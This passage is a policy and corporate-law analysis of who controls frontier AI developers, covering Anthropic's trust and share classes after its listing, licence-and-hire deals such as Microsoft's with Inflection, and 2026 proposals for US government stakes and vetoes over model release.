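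The founders' control depends very little on what they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast just over half of the general vote. The company argues that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). Giving away most of their shares would at least leave the founders with less to gain financially from a profitable but dangerous decision.

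A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders, so a 60–40 division among public investors would decide the matter. This should seldom happen while all seven founders remain, since seven people can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless somebody abstains. If departures left an even number of founders, a tie would be possible even without abstentions. Departures would also concentrate control. With three founders left, two of them could direct half the company's votes.

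The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the holding company. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not, but they could replace them only gradually, because the board would be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Class T has no end date. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, concludes in the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and that the trust will run it after that.

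Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL. The trust was meant to provide independent oversight, but its voting power legally allows a founder to help run the committee that usually deals with board appointments, although the trust still elects its own directors.

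### When the trust and the founders disagree

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who "actually gets to say no" when commercial interests and the mission conflict. The answer depends on which decision is at issue.

The closest thing the trust has to a veto is its power to block a sale of Anthropic, which the founders can also block. Under Delaware law, the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so four directors chosen by the trust could stop it there. If the board approved the merger, the founders could still defeat it with the Class F share. The same is true of most changes to the charter.

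The trust is strongest on decisions to license or transfer model weights, provided that the notice duty works. Shareholders probably have no vote on these decisions, and the Class F share gives the founders no formal say. If the question came to the board, the trust's directors would win as long as all four seats were full and the four agreed.

Managers normally decide whether to train a model, use it internally or release it. The board can overrule them, but only if someone brings the decision to it. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a contractual right to halt a release, while Anthropic's has only the authority the board gives it. Its members also have other demands on their time, including Narasimhan's job running Novartis.

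The hardest conflict would be an attempt to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, which four directors could do by voting together. The founders could keep him on the board, because the Class F share elects the seats that the trust does not, but they could not remove the directors who had dismissed him. The trust would formally prevail, but the dismissal might not last. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was reinstated after four days.

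OpenAI's board gave way when nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's business partners have no votes either, but they have some leverage. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing and that Anthropic can still request another $10 billion in financing from it, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and has offered to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. No single supplier seems to hold Microsoft's position at OpenAI, so a mass departure would be harder to arrange. But Anthropic's employees now have votes, so they may not need to threaten to leave.

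### Who can change or abolish the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said it expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic said it allowed for changes because the trust was an experiment and its design might need correcting.

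Critics thought this left the trust powerless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published by AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that the details were secret. It added that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

AI Lab Watch then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that changing the trust's provisions required both a shareholder vote at a level called the "Transfer Approval Threshold" and the support of 75% of the board. The site called the absence of anything worse a small positive sign but kept its other concerns. The board requirement was a useful safeguard because, once the trust elected most of the directors, nobody could reach 75% without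 some of the trust's appointees.

Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026, and loops found no clause in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. The company could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. This is close to the strongest protection Delaware law offers, but loops doubted that the charter contained all the relevant terms. If the failsafe provisions still existed, they had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

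The charter protects Class T from being abolished without its holder's consent, but a failsafe in the trust agreement would let shareholders get around that protection without breaching the charter. If they could rewrite the trust or replace its trustees, they could change who gives the consent. Magnum did something similar at Ben & Jerry's when it changed who was eligible to sit on the board. Assessing a veto therefore requires checking the rules that govern its holder as well as those that govern the share.

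After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the share structure. The Class F share gives the founders a majority of the general vote, but that would not be enough if overriding the trust's protections also required employees' approval. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. On this reading, the 2023 failsafe survives in a new form, with employees replacing the outside investors who could once have supplied the supermajority.

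The change has the advantage that outside shareholders, who have the most to gain from removing a safety check, can't remove this one. The founders can't remove it alone either. They would have to make their case openly to thousands of people, many of whom joined the company because of its mission.

But employees are not neutral, since they work for the founders and much of their pay is likely to be in shares whose price would fall if the trust delayed an important model. Although public investors have almost no votes at Anthropic, pressure from the stock market could reach the trust through the staff. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023 when they were about to sell shares at a high valuation. The size of the majority Class E requires therefore matters a great deal. If a bare majority is enough, a popular chief executive could probably win such a vote within weeks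 of being dismissed, while a requirement of, say, 85% would let a determined minority of staff keep the trust in place.

In a long fight, the founders would probably win as long as they kept the employees' support. The trust could still make them fight in public, and a chief executive might drop a plan rather than do that. KSL reports that even if the Class T share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions protect the mission only weakly, because the law for public benefit corporations lets directors decide how to balance the public benefit against other interests.

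The listing did allow more investors to sue over that balance. Before it, plaintiffs needed to own 2% of Anthropic, which would have cost many billions of dollars. Now they need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A foundation or a group of worried investors could afford that, although they would still find it hard to overturn the directors' decisions.

### Secrecy, expertise and accountability

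In October 2026 loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which the charter suggests the trust has signed. The voting agreement might require the trustees to appoint certain kinds of directors, which would leave the trust with less freedom than the charter implies. Anthropic disclosed much more about the structure in its prospectus later that month, and a listed company has to publish its charter and report changes to it. However, loops notes that the trust itself does not have to make public filings.

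Mowshowitz has a different complaint, about the trustees' backgrounds. He thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the October list supports him. The four trustees have run a health charity, a think tank, a central bank and a physics laboratory or research group. Christiano, the best-known safety researcher among the first trustees, now helps oversee a competitor. The directors the trustees have chosen come mostly from business.

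A defender could answer that the trustees' job is to choose directors, and that people who have run large institutions are good at judging who will stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under pressure, and Fontaine and Stubbs know how governments assess dangerous technologies. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) calls Bernanke a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. The defence is weaker for the notice duties. Trustees notified that Anthropic is about to transfer a sufficiently capable model have to judge quickly how dangerous it is, and they would need independent technical advice if none of them could do this.

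Other critics worry instead that mission boards have too much power. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's directors "could do whatever they wanted" regardless of the damage to Unilever, and that removing them was hard. He called it an "ill-considered arrangement" and had assumed nobody would copy it. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, but they serve one-year terms and cannot run the business, and founders and employees could override them. Critics who want a stronger trust and critics who want a more accountable one therefore object to the same clause for opposite reasons.

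Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the trust structure, but investors still bought the shares. Zinner reports that Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, above the offer price. Buyers may have accepted the trust because the founders can probably overrule it, so the sale is weak evidence of what they would pay for a company if nobody inside it could remove the veto.

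The trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's management, and the company has warmly announced each director the trust has appointed. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is because the trustees agree with the founders, settle their objections in private, or have not looked for reasons to object.

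## Licence-and-hire deals: moving an AI developer without buying it

Anthropic's trust could stop a merger because the directors it elects would have to approve it. Since 2024, however, large technology companies have used licence-and-hire deals, also called reverse acquihires, to get technology and staff from smaller AI firms without a merger. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI has the fullest public record because Britain's competition authority investigated it and published most of its reasoning.

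### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. It trained its own language models and ran a free chatbot called Pi. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported that most of Inflection's 70 employees were going with them.

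Microsoft also signed four agreements, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The CMA withheld the sums, but Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reports most of them.

| Agreement | Effect | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Microsoft could use Inflection's intellectual property, and so could anyone else Inflection chose | $620 million |
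| Waiver | Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the hiring | About $30 million |
| Credit line | Microsoft lent Inflection more and dropped limits on how it could spend the money | $140 million before the change |
| Transition services | Some of the staff who had moved would give Inflection technical help for a time | Not reported |

Inflection used the licence fee to pay investors, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*. Investors in the first large round got back 1.5 times their money, and those in the later $1.3 billion round got 1.1 times. Paying everyone in the later round at that rate would have cost over $1.4 billion, more than the $650 million deal, so either some investors were not paid or part of the money came from elsewhere.

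Inflection kept its name, its models and Pi. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned from consumers to business customers. In August 2024 it said it would limit free use of Pi to save computing power.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in buying Inflection outright because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not need the users or trademark of Inflection's chatbot, Pi. If that is true, a buyer can avoid a veto over a sale without intending to, because it wants the people and the technology more than the company.

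### Why a veto over a sale would not have applied

Suppose a public body had held a veto over any merger involving Inflection, any purchase of a majority of its shares and any sale of substantially all its assets. The deal would have passed it at every step:

1. The CMA cites a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024. It led to a licence and job offers, so there was no purchase to block.
2. Inflection and its shareholders signed the waiver. They gave up a right to sue but transferred no shares, and no part of the business.
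3. Inflection granted the licence. It still owned everything it had owned before, so it had not sold its assets.
4. Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees. Those who accepted resigned and signed new contracts, and a company does not own its staff.
5. Inflection paid its investors, who remained the owners of a company with new managers and few of its original employees.

Microsoft announced the deal 18 days after the date on the letter. Even if a veto had covered the deal, its holder would have had to act quickly. By comparison, Belgium's energy minister has 21 days to oppose a pipeline sale.

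Rules requiring a shareholder vote on asset sales, such as Delaware's, would not have applied to the deal, for the same reasons. Inflection's shareholders still had some say, because Microsoft wanted their signatures on the waiver. A public body with a veto over sales would have had no claims to waive, so nobody would have needed its signature.

American merger law requires companies to report large purchases of stock or assets and wait before completing them. The threshold for most deals is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). Microsoft paid far more than that, but its deal was not formally a purchase of stock or assets.

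### When a team counts as a business

Microsoft did not have to notify the CMA, whose own staff spotted the deal. To review it, the CMA first had to find that Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which British law defines as all or part of a business's activities. Acquiring only "bare assets", such as equipment and recruits the buyer could have found separately, does not count. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, Britain's Supreme Court said the test is whether the buyer gains something extra because the assets had already worked together.

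Microsoft argued that it had acquired bare assets. It said each employee had chosen to resign, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. It also said that the licence only protected the new recruits from lawsuits over using what they knew, and that Inflection remained free to sell its technology to others.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal and disagreed. AI models go out of date quickly, so intellectual property loses its value unless a skilled team keeps developing it. The CMA therefore treated the team as the core of any business that develops models or chatbots, and held that acquiring Inflection's team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence. Microsoft gained a group with shared projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by recruiting people one at a time. The separate job offers did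 not change this, because Microsoft made them only after Inflection signed the waiver.

The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection did not meet the revenue test, so the CMA counted British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft's share was 60–70%, including at most five percentage points from Inflection's chatbot, Pi. The CMA included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because it considered that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT's traffic, the CMA might have had no power over the deal. In March 2025 the CMA declined to treat the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership itself as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control.

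The CMA cleared the Inflection deal on 4 September 2024. It found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and had struggled to keep them, and that competitors did not see its main selling point, emotional intelligence, as a threat. Inflection's former staff had by then been at Microsoft for more than five months, so a finding against the deal would have come too late to keep the technology from Microsoft. The CMA considered only competition, whereas a body worried about dangerous models would care who could now build and run them, even if few people had used Pi.

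The CMA's definition of an enterprise could be useful in a public-interest veto because it would cover a deal like Inflection's whatever form the contracts took. But applying it requires a judgement about the whole arrangement, which a developer might not be able to predict. The French share in Elf failed in court partly because investors could not tell when the minister would object.

### Larger deals since Inflection

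Later buyers used variations on the same structure. The figures for Character.AI, Scale AI and Windsurf are press estimates.

| Deal | Price | What the buyer got | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence; both founders and some researchers | The chatbot service and most staff |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | About $14.3 billion | 49% of the shares, without votes; the chief executive and some staff | Voting control and the data business |
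| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence; the chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The product and most staff |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion | Non-exclusive licence to chip technology; the founder and several executives | The company |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion | Licence to model-building software; 109 staff | The company |
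| Amazon and Decart, November 2026 | $7.5 billion, reportedly | Key assets | Not reported |

Meta was unusual in buying shares, but a veto triggered by the purchase of a majority, or of voting control, would still not have stopped it. In Windsurf's case, a veto over a sale would have applied to the AI company Cognition's purchase of the rest of the firm, which came days after Google had taken a licence and hired its leaders.

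What remains after such a deal can still have value. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158* that Cognition raised money at a valuation of $48 billion in September 2026, although the company also had a successful product of its own.

Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of the price of its Groq deal as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to separate assets, and American accounting rules allow it only when the buyer has acquired a business. Accounting and merger law define a business differently, so the goodwill entry does not prove that Nvidia should have reported the deal, but it fits the CMA's view that the combination is worth more than the parts.

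In August 2026, Poolside insisted in a letter that its arrangement with Nvidia was not an acquisition (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). That month, Google was negotiating a $1.5 billion deal for the technology and staff of Mechanize, another startup (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*). Amazon's deal with Decart is the closest of these to an ordinary sale. *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as an acquisition of assets, so a veto over asset sales might have applied if those assets made up most of the company.

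### How American and European authorities have responded

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers alongside the Justice Department, began to examine these deals publicly in January 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In February, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged both agencies to act, calling the deals "de facto mergers".

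In March an FTC official warned that companies might already be breaking the law by not reporting licence-and-hire deals (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). But the same month the FTC asked whether the filing rules covered such deals adequately, in its *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). It was concerned that the deals left firms "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies would have had less reason to ask if the existing rules clearly applied.

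Industry groups oppose a broader rule. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argues that these deals transfer neither control nor ownership, and that the licensor can keep licensing its technology, even to the buyer's competitors. That was formally true of Inflection, but it is less convincing when nearly everyone who could improve the technology has left. Engine, which represents startups, worries that a broad definition would discourage ordinary hiring and licensing, and says that making acquisitions harder encourages firms to use licence-and-hire deals instead.

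The FTC expected to propose new filing rules by the end of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026), but seems not to have done so by early December. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the agency was getting better at spotting these deals before they closed.

The Justice Department has gone further with Groq, investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026), Stanciuc expects a difficult case, because antitrust law usually depends on whether control has changed hands and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. Fines might deter the next buyer, but they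 would not restore Groq as an independent competitor.

In 2024, seven EU member states asked the European Commission to review the Inflection deal. They withdrew their requests after the European Court of Justice ruled in another case that countries could not refer mergers they had no power to review themselves. Torys reports that the Commission now encourages member states to refer licence-and-hire deals that fall below the usual thresholds, but a country can do so only if its own law covers the deal.

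### What a veto can reach, and what it should leave alone

A public-interest veto should not stop employees from resigning. California, where several leading AI developers are based, treats almost all non-compete clauses as void. One exception allows people who sell their stake in a business to promise the buyer not to compete, but it does not help the holder of a veto if nobody sells a stake.

Other American states give employers more room to use non-competes. The FTC has abandoned its nationwide ban on them, but it still takes action against individual companies over non-competes and no-hire agreements, in which companies promise not to recruit each other's staff, according to the law firm Proskauer. A public body that demanded a no-hire agreement from a developer's suppliers could therefore be asking for something unlawful.

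A rule that stopped employees from leaving would also be unfair to them. They do not choose a veto's terms, and competing job offers are one of the main reasons AI researchers are well paid. Employees who think a developer is careless about safety need to be able to leave.

A veto can instead cover what the company does. Microsoft needed a licence to Inflection's technology, and a public body could require developers to get its consent before they license their technology, copy model weights or give others access to them. The clause would have to cover non-exclusive licences, since most of these deals used them. It would also have to cover licences granted years earlier, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI's staff threatened to join it in 2023.

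The holder could also refuse the waiver. Microsoft insisted on one before making any job offers, which suggests it took the risk of a lawsuit seriously. Without a waiver, Inflection's employees could still have moved to Microsoft, but Inflection could have sued if they used its trade secrets there.

A veto could also cover payments, because Inflection's investors had little reason to cooperate unless they got their money back. It could apply to unusually large licence fees, or to payments to shareholders after much of the staff leaves. The threshold would need to be high, because developers also earn ordinary income from licences.

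Coordinated hiring is harder to cover. A veto could stop the developer from helping a buyer recruit its staff, for example by sharing lists of employees or agreeing to end their contracts early. Its terms could also require the developer to tell the veto holder when a large part of a research team receives offers from the same company. A charter binds only the developer, so a duty on the buyer to report mass hiring would need a statute. Britain's investment screening law already lets ministers review technology licences, but it does not let them control where people work.

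These controls would be more likely to delay a determined buyer than to stop it. If the CMA is right that the team is the core of the business, 70 people with enough computing power could rebuild much of what they left behind. They would have to write new code and train new models without using their old employer's secrets, which would probably take longer if they had left a developer with thousands of staff and much larger training runs. A veto that covered only sales would worsen the problem Engine describes by giving buyers another reason to choose a licence-and-hire deal.

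## The 2026 proposals for government stakes in AI developers

A government with seats on a developer's board might hear of a licence-and-hire deal in time to object. During 2026 a senator, the president and OpenAI all suggested giving the American public a stake in the leading AI developers, though mostly to share the profits. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. That depends on whether the stake gives the public money, votes or a veto.

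### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares until the government, through a public fund, held half of every class. Congress could then spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing. Sanders' office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), so the annual 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

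The tax would apply to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year. The bill would therefore cover chipmakers as well as AI developers, but it could miss a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally, because it might earn very little.

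Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The separated company could not be "held by any entity engaged in any business" other than AI. Read literally, this restriction might force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of both chambers, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue them for putting these goals ahead of shareholders' returns, a protection that directors chosen by Anthropic's trust lack.

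The bill contains no express veto. Sanders has argued that votes and equal representation on each board would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens" (quoted in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier on Security, 2026). He is right about some decisions, because half the votes in a Delaware company are enough to block a merger, a charter amendment or a sale of substantially all the assets. But the commission could influence the training, release or copying of a model only through its directors, and only if they found out in time.

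The drafters addressed some forms of circumvention. A company that later issued shares to investors or employees would have to issue the same number to the fund, so it could not dilute the government's half. If a company underpaid the tax, the government's share would rise to 60%, which would give the commission a majority. An AI company that moved its legal home abroad would still be treated as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders still owned most of it or if most of its management stayed in the United States, with some exceptions.

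The same clauses could weaken existing public-interest vetoes. The bill would give the government half of OpenAI's Class N shares, whatever the company's charter says, so the OpenAI Foundation would have to share its power to appoint directors. Anthropic would have to create a second Class T share, and the trust and the commission would have equal votes on the directors whom the trust now chooses alone. The bill has no rule for breaking a tie between them.

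Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, but the broader idea has supporters in both parties and in the AI industry.

### OpenAI's offer and the president's remarks

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026, before Sanders introduced his bill. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, but the paper did not specify where the money would come from. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic as also favouring a sovereign wealth fund, partly to "shape the sector's behavior", which suggests an interest in influence as well as income.

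President Trump took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that a stake could become "a partnership with the American public" and make people rich. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reports that some leading companies did not expect the announcement. Five days later, Trump said he would soon meet 12 to 15 executives and expected them to agree to "giving back", according to Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026). In these remarks he spoke about money and public opinion but did not mention votes or blocking decisions.

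Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders that month and said he could not support a 50% stake but would help promote the general idea. On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) explains that under the plan, OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund and other American developers would make similar gifts. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary.

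Nobody had settled whether the donated shares would carry voting rights. Even if they did, 5% of OpenAI's ordinary votes would give the government very little control, because the Foundation appoints the directors. A veto would need separate terms, and the Foundation would probably have to agree to them.

### Intel: money in place of conditions

The government already has a passive stake in a large technology company, the chipmaker Intel. It took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025, using money that Congress had appropriated for American chip factories. In return, according to Harrell, the Commerce Department paid out Intel's grants sooner and released the company, as far as the law allowed, from most of its obligations under them.

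Those obligations had given the government some control, because it could reclaim the money if Intel failed to meet them. It gave up part of that control for a share of Intel's profits. The stake has been a good investment so far, with Intel's shares up nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios, although other chip stocks had also risen sharply. But the deal shows that taking a stake in a company can reduce a government's control over it.

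| | Money | Votes | Veto | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4825 | Half of every class of shares | Yes, with board seats | None written, but half the votes can block a merger | Introduced; unlikely to pass this Congress |
| OpenAI's April paper | Returns paid to citizens | Not specified | None | Ideas for discussion |
| OpenAI's 5% offer | About $42.6 billion at the March 2026 valuation | Undecided | None reported | Apparently no agreement |
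| Trump's June remarks | A public share of unstated size | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Apparently no formal plan |
| Intel | 9.9% of the company | Passive stake | None | In force since August 2025 |

### Influence without a veto

The American government already has some influence over when developers release models. On 2 June 2026, three days before his remarks about public stakes, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order gave several departments 60 days to design a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models" and a voluntary programme for reviewing them before release. The National Security Agency runs the classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to allow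 for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans.

Pillsbury, another law firm, points out that the order does not require developers to get the government's approval, but in practice it may be hard to release a model over the government's objection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days before news of the 5% offer. In early July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios, and Altman said the process was not quite "optimal".

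OpenAI had good reasons to wait even if no law required it to. It wanted the government as a shareholder, and ignoring a voluntary review would have strengthened the case for a compulsory one. A threat from the government was similarly enough to keep US Steel's Granite City plant running, but a charter clause backed that threat. An informal request to an AI developer has no published criteria and produces no decision for a court to review, and the next president could stop making such requests.

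The administration added a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

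The auditors could supply information that most veto holders in earlier cases lacked. But an auditor who finds a serious problem cannot stop a release. Someone with the power to act must receive the report, and a voluntary accord gives no one that power.

### China's 1% stakes

The Chinese government influences technology companies that stay in private hands by taking stakes known as special management shares, which can be as small as 1% of a major firm. Slatton writes in *When the Government Gets Into Business*, a blog post warning against American government stakes, that each holding comes with a board seat and influence over major decisions. A shareholder with 1% of the votes could not normally elect a director, so the influence comes from special rights, as it does with a European golden share.

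The effect of the shares themselves is harder to judge. A state director can object to a plan before managers commit to it, in which case the public would never see a refusal. The Chinese government also has extensive regulatory power over these companies and could pressure them without owning any shares, so a company that gives way may be responding to that power rather than to the government's rights as a shareholder.

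The Chinese stakes are still a useful comparison because they give the state considerable influence for very little money, while OpenAI's reported offer would give Washington a lot of money without settling how much influence it would have. But American companies often sue their government and win, so a director who relied on the state's general power over the company would have much less authority in the United States.

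### How the United States could obtain a veto

The administration has acquired stakes in companies through the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act (which funded Intel's grants) and the conversion of government loans into shares, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. None of these offers an easy way to obtain a veto over a frontier AI developer.

The government got its golden share in US Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale, but the power it used covers only foreign buyers. Developers do not need federal permission to release a model, so the government has no approval to withhold. It could attach conditions to other things developers want, such as contracts or licences, but Harrell expects that somebody would eventually sue if the administration regularly demanded shares in return.

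The government could require a stake as a condition of funding. Harrell thinks the CHIPS Act is broad enough to allow the Intel stake, although the deal strained the law's purpose. The government also took stock and warrants worth 15% of MP Materials, a rare earths company, under a part of the Defense Production Act that lets it set aside many other legal limits. These deals worked because the companies wanted public support. When the Biden administration ran the CHIPS programme, most chipmakers would have refused grants that required them to hand over shares. Anthropic raised over $100 billion in November 2026, so a federal grant would have to be enormous, or come during a crisis, to buy much control over it.

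The government could buy stakes only with money Congress has appropriated, and 5% of OpenAI alone would cost more than $40 billion. Ordinary shares would not provide a veto, least of all at Anthropic, where the founders' share carries more votes than all the listed shares combined. It would be better to buy a few shares and negotiate consent rights in a contract, as Delaware law now allows. A small stake would probably also avoid the Government Corporation Control Act, a 1945 law that might limit purchases of a majority.

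OpenAI's offer to give the government a stake would avoid the cost of buying one, but according to Axios, a deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress. The lack of a clear legal basis might not matter at first, because a company that offered the stake is unlikely to sue. A veto is more likely to be challenged than a passive stake. The first time the government blocked a valuable release, the company would have a strong reason to argue that the government never had the authority to accept the veto, even if the company had offered it.

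Congress could create the veto directly by statute. This is the most secure route, but it would face the most serious constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and investors would argue that S. 4825 takes half of their companies without payment.

Sanders's bill describes the transfer as an excise tax, presumably because the government does not have to compensate people for taxes. A court might still treat it as a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it required them to set aside. A statute that created only a veto would be easier to defend, because investors would keep all their shares and would have to show that the restriction went far enough to be a taking.

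The president could not impose a veto without such a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had acted unlawfully when he seized steel mills.

### Objections to government stakes, and the replies

Government stakes create a conflict of interest. Axios notes that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% holding worth $42.6 billion would lose over $4 billion. Under Sanders's plan, the public would receive annual payments that depended partly on a model's success, even if people needed protection from that model.

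Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI, and that the law cap or suspend the fund's votes. Canada and Norway run large public funds at some distance from politicians. The Hoover Institution reports that the Canadian fund's board, not elected officials, appoints its managers, and that changing its governing law takes broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, still gets drawn into political disputes over which companies it should own.

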